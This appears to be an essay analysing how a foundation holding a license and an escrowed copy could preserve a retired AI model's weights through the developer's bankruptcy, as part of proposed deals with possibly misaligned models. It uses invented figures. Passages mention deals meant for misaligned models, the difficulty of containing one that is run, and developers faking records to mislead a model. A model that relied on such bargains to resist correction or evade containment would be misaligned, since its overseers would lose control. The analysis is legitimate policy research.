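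Delaware, by contrast, has proposed testing a type of company that an AI agent would manage and that could hold property in its own name (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). Such a company could presumably hold a license. But the trial would last only 30 months, and officials could ask a court to dissolve a company sooner. Each company would also have a single owner. If that owner were the developer and it went bankrupt, its trustee would take over its stake in the licensee.

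Stastny and his co-authors instead propose a foundation whose trustees would represent the model's interests and sign contracts for it. The developer would donate money to the foundation for the model's benefit. The foundation might also have to ensure that the model's weights, important conversations and records of its actions are kept, so that someone could later judge whether the model had kept its side of the deal.

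Under *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, the developer signs contracts with individuals the model trusts, who promise the model that they will spend the money as it asks. A court would enforce the contracts but not the promises to the model. The paper credits its core idea to a discussion with Professor Gabriel Weil.

Neither proposal deals with the developer's bankruptcy. Money the developer has already given to a foundation belongs to the foundation, unless a bankruptcy trustee can undo the gift. If the developer has only promised the money, the promise becomes an unsecured claim, so a trusted person might have only a small fraction of the money to spend for the model. Section 365(n) doesn't help, because a promise of money is not a license.

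*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that the developer can complete soon and cannot easily reverse. A license granted today fits that advice better than a promise to store weights for decades.

### A foundation with a license

The following design is an application of Section 365(n) that neither proposal suggests and no court has considered. Its figures are invented.

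In January 2027 a solvent developer releases a model with one trillion weights and signs a 50-year contract with an independent foundation. The contract "hereby grants" the foundation a nonexclusive license to copy, store, modify and run the model for preservation and research, but not to sell access to it. The license covers the code as well as the weights, in case a court decides that the weights alone don't qualify. The developer also promises to give the foundation a copy of the model if the developer stops storing it.

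An escrow agent holds another copy from the start. According to Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow*, standard escrow agreements don't usually deal with model weights, so this agreement should list the weights, the code and the instructions for running them.

The foundation pays the developer a royalty of $10,000 a year. It pays another $5,000 a year for the developer to store the model and certify every three months that its copy is intact. If a certificate is more than 30 days late, the escrow agent must release its own copy.

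The developer retires the model in 2029 and files under Chapter 11 in March 2030. The foundation immediately sends the trustee a written request under paragraph (n)(4). The trustee chooses to keep storing the weights because storage is cheap. In September the trustee rejects the contract, so the developer no longer has to store the model or certify anything, and the foundation stops paying the $5,000.

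The foundation elects in writing to keep its rights and sends a second request, this time under paragraph (n)(3). The trustee must now hand over any copy it holds, because the contract promised one. But suppose the storage account has already closed and the trustee has nothing to deliver. The October certificate doesn't arrive, so in November the foundation asks the escrow agent for its copy, and the trustee may not interfere. The foundation checks the file for alterations by comparing it with a digital fingerprint that the developer supplied in 2027.

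At two bytes per weight, the file takes up two terabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, so nearly all of the foundation's storage cost is for security. If the model requires 16 AI chips at $3 an hour each, running it nonstop for a year costs $420,480.

| Yearly cost to the foundation | Before rejection | After release, stored only | After release, running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
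| Developer's storage and certificates | $5,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Escrow agent, who keeps a backup | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Foundation's own secure storage | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Computing | $0 | $0 | $420,480 |
| Total | $35,000 | $80,000 | $500,480 |

If the foundation can spend 4 percent of its endowment each year, it needs an endowment of $2 million to store the model and about $12.5 million to run it continuously. Running it for 100 hours a year would add only $4,800 to the annual cost of storage.

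If the foundation paid once in advance, it could not lose its rights by missing a royalty payment. But a Delaware court might then find that the contract was not executory. In that case the foundation, like the hospital chain, could not demand its copy from the trustee and would depend more on the escrow.

### Permission without a duty

The license allows the foundation to keep and run the model but does not require it to do either. The promise therefore depends on the foundation's continued interest instead of the company's solvency.

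The foundation's charter can make preservation its purpose. A state attorney general can usually enforce a charity's purposes, but is unlikely to make an unused AI model a priority. Stastny and his co-authors expected that it would be hard to legally bind trustees to such a mission, and advised choosing people who care about it. In the discussion under *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, one contributor expected credibility to come mostly from particular people's habit of keeping promises, not from legal mechanisms.

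The foundation could also run out of money. The license should let the foundation transfer its rights to another nonprofit that accepts the same duties. Otherwise, the foundation might need the consent of whoever owns the model by then.

If the arrangement is meant to persuade a model to cooperate, the model must also believe that the arrangement exists. Another contributor to the same discussion pointed out that a developer could fake the contract. A separate foundation with public records would make this harder, but a developer that controls everything the model reads could fake the records too.

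### A cheap license

A trustee may try to undo the license by arguing that the developer granted it for too little, especially if the developer was already insolvent when it signed. The foundation's best protection is to sign when the model is released and the developer is financially healthy. The limits on the license also help, because a right to store and study a model, without selling access, has a low market value. At a discount rate of 4 percent, 50 years of royalties are worth about $215,000 today. If an independent appraiser values the license at $200,000, the trustee has a weak argument that the price was too low.

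The low value becomes a weakness if the trustee tries to sell the weights free and clear of the license. A court that allowed the sale might protect the foundation by awarding it $200,000 from the sale price. The money could fairly compensate an ordinary business, but a foundation that exists to preserve this model can't use it to buy another copy. The foundation should object to the sale and ask to keep its license.

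### Models released later

A license to one model gives the foundation no rights in the next one. A better contract would grant a license to each new model on the day of its release and require the developer to deposit a copy that day. The foundation would still be unable to obtain models that the developer finished after filing for bankruptcy.

Deposits would have to be frequent. Anthropic listed 16 active Claude models in December 2026, and a foundation that collected copies once a year could easily miss several.

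The foundation also gets no help keeping old software running. By 2045 the code in the deposit may not run on any computer the foundation can rent. The foundation would then need the right to modify the code and enough money to pay someone to do the work.

### Theft, leaks and export controls

Each additional copy gives thieves another target, and a foundation that spends $50,000 a year on security can't protect frontier weights as well as a large developer can. A developer could reasonably refuse to hand over its newest model on these terms, but it might agree to deposit an encrypted file, with the key split between the foundation and a second independent body. A thief would then need both parts of the key to use the file, and the developer's bankruptcy would not affect either part.

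Running the model is riskier than storing it. The deals that Stastny and his co-authors propose are meant for misaligned models, and a small foundation may lack the means to contain one. To avoid the problem in *Storm*, the contract could immediately grant the right to run the model but postpone its use until an independent reviewer judges it safe.

If the weights leaked and spread widely, they would no longer be a trade secret, and a trustee could argue that it no longer had to deliver the file. The foundation could also owe damages if the leak was its fault. The leak might preserve the model better than the license would, since many people would have copies, but nobody could control how they used them.

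The government may also restrict access. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company shut off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the order, but its most likely basis is a 2018 export-control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* describes a June 30 letter that resolved the dispute after Anthropic made security commitments.

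A similar order could stop the foundation from employing a foreign engineer or keeping a backup abroad. Such a restriction would conflict with both proposals for deals. Stastny and his co-authors suggest that the United States may not be the best place for their foundation, and the other proposal would spread the promises among people in several countries, including China. Section 365(n) would not override an export order, because it binds the trustee, not the Commerce Department.

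### Whether to ask for exclusivity

A foundation that wants to preserve a model doesn't need to be the only one with a copy, so it doesn't need an exclusive license, even though a court would enforce exclusivity after rejection. No developer would grant an exclusive right to run a model it was still selling, because it could no longer offer the model to customers. Such a license would also be worth far more than $200,000, so granting it for a royalty of $10,000 a year would look like a gift, which a trustee could undo.

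A narrower exclusive right could help if the developer has also promised to limit what others do with the model. For example, it might have promised that nobody would retrain the retired model to remove its safety training. If the foundation held the exclusive right to modify that model, it could ask a court to stop the trustee from licensing the weights to a company that planned such retraining.

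The developer may not accept even this, because it may build its next model by training the old one further. The contract would have to allow that, and a buyer of the weights would want the same freedom. If the promise is only to preserve the model, the foundation should accept a nonexclusive license and use its bargaining power to get a complete copy into escrow.
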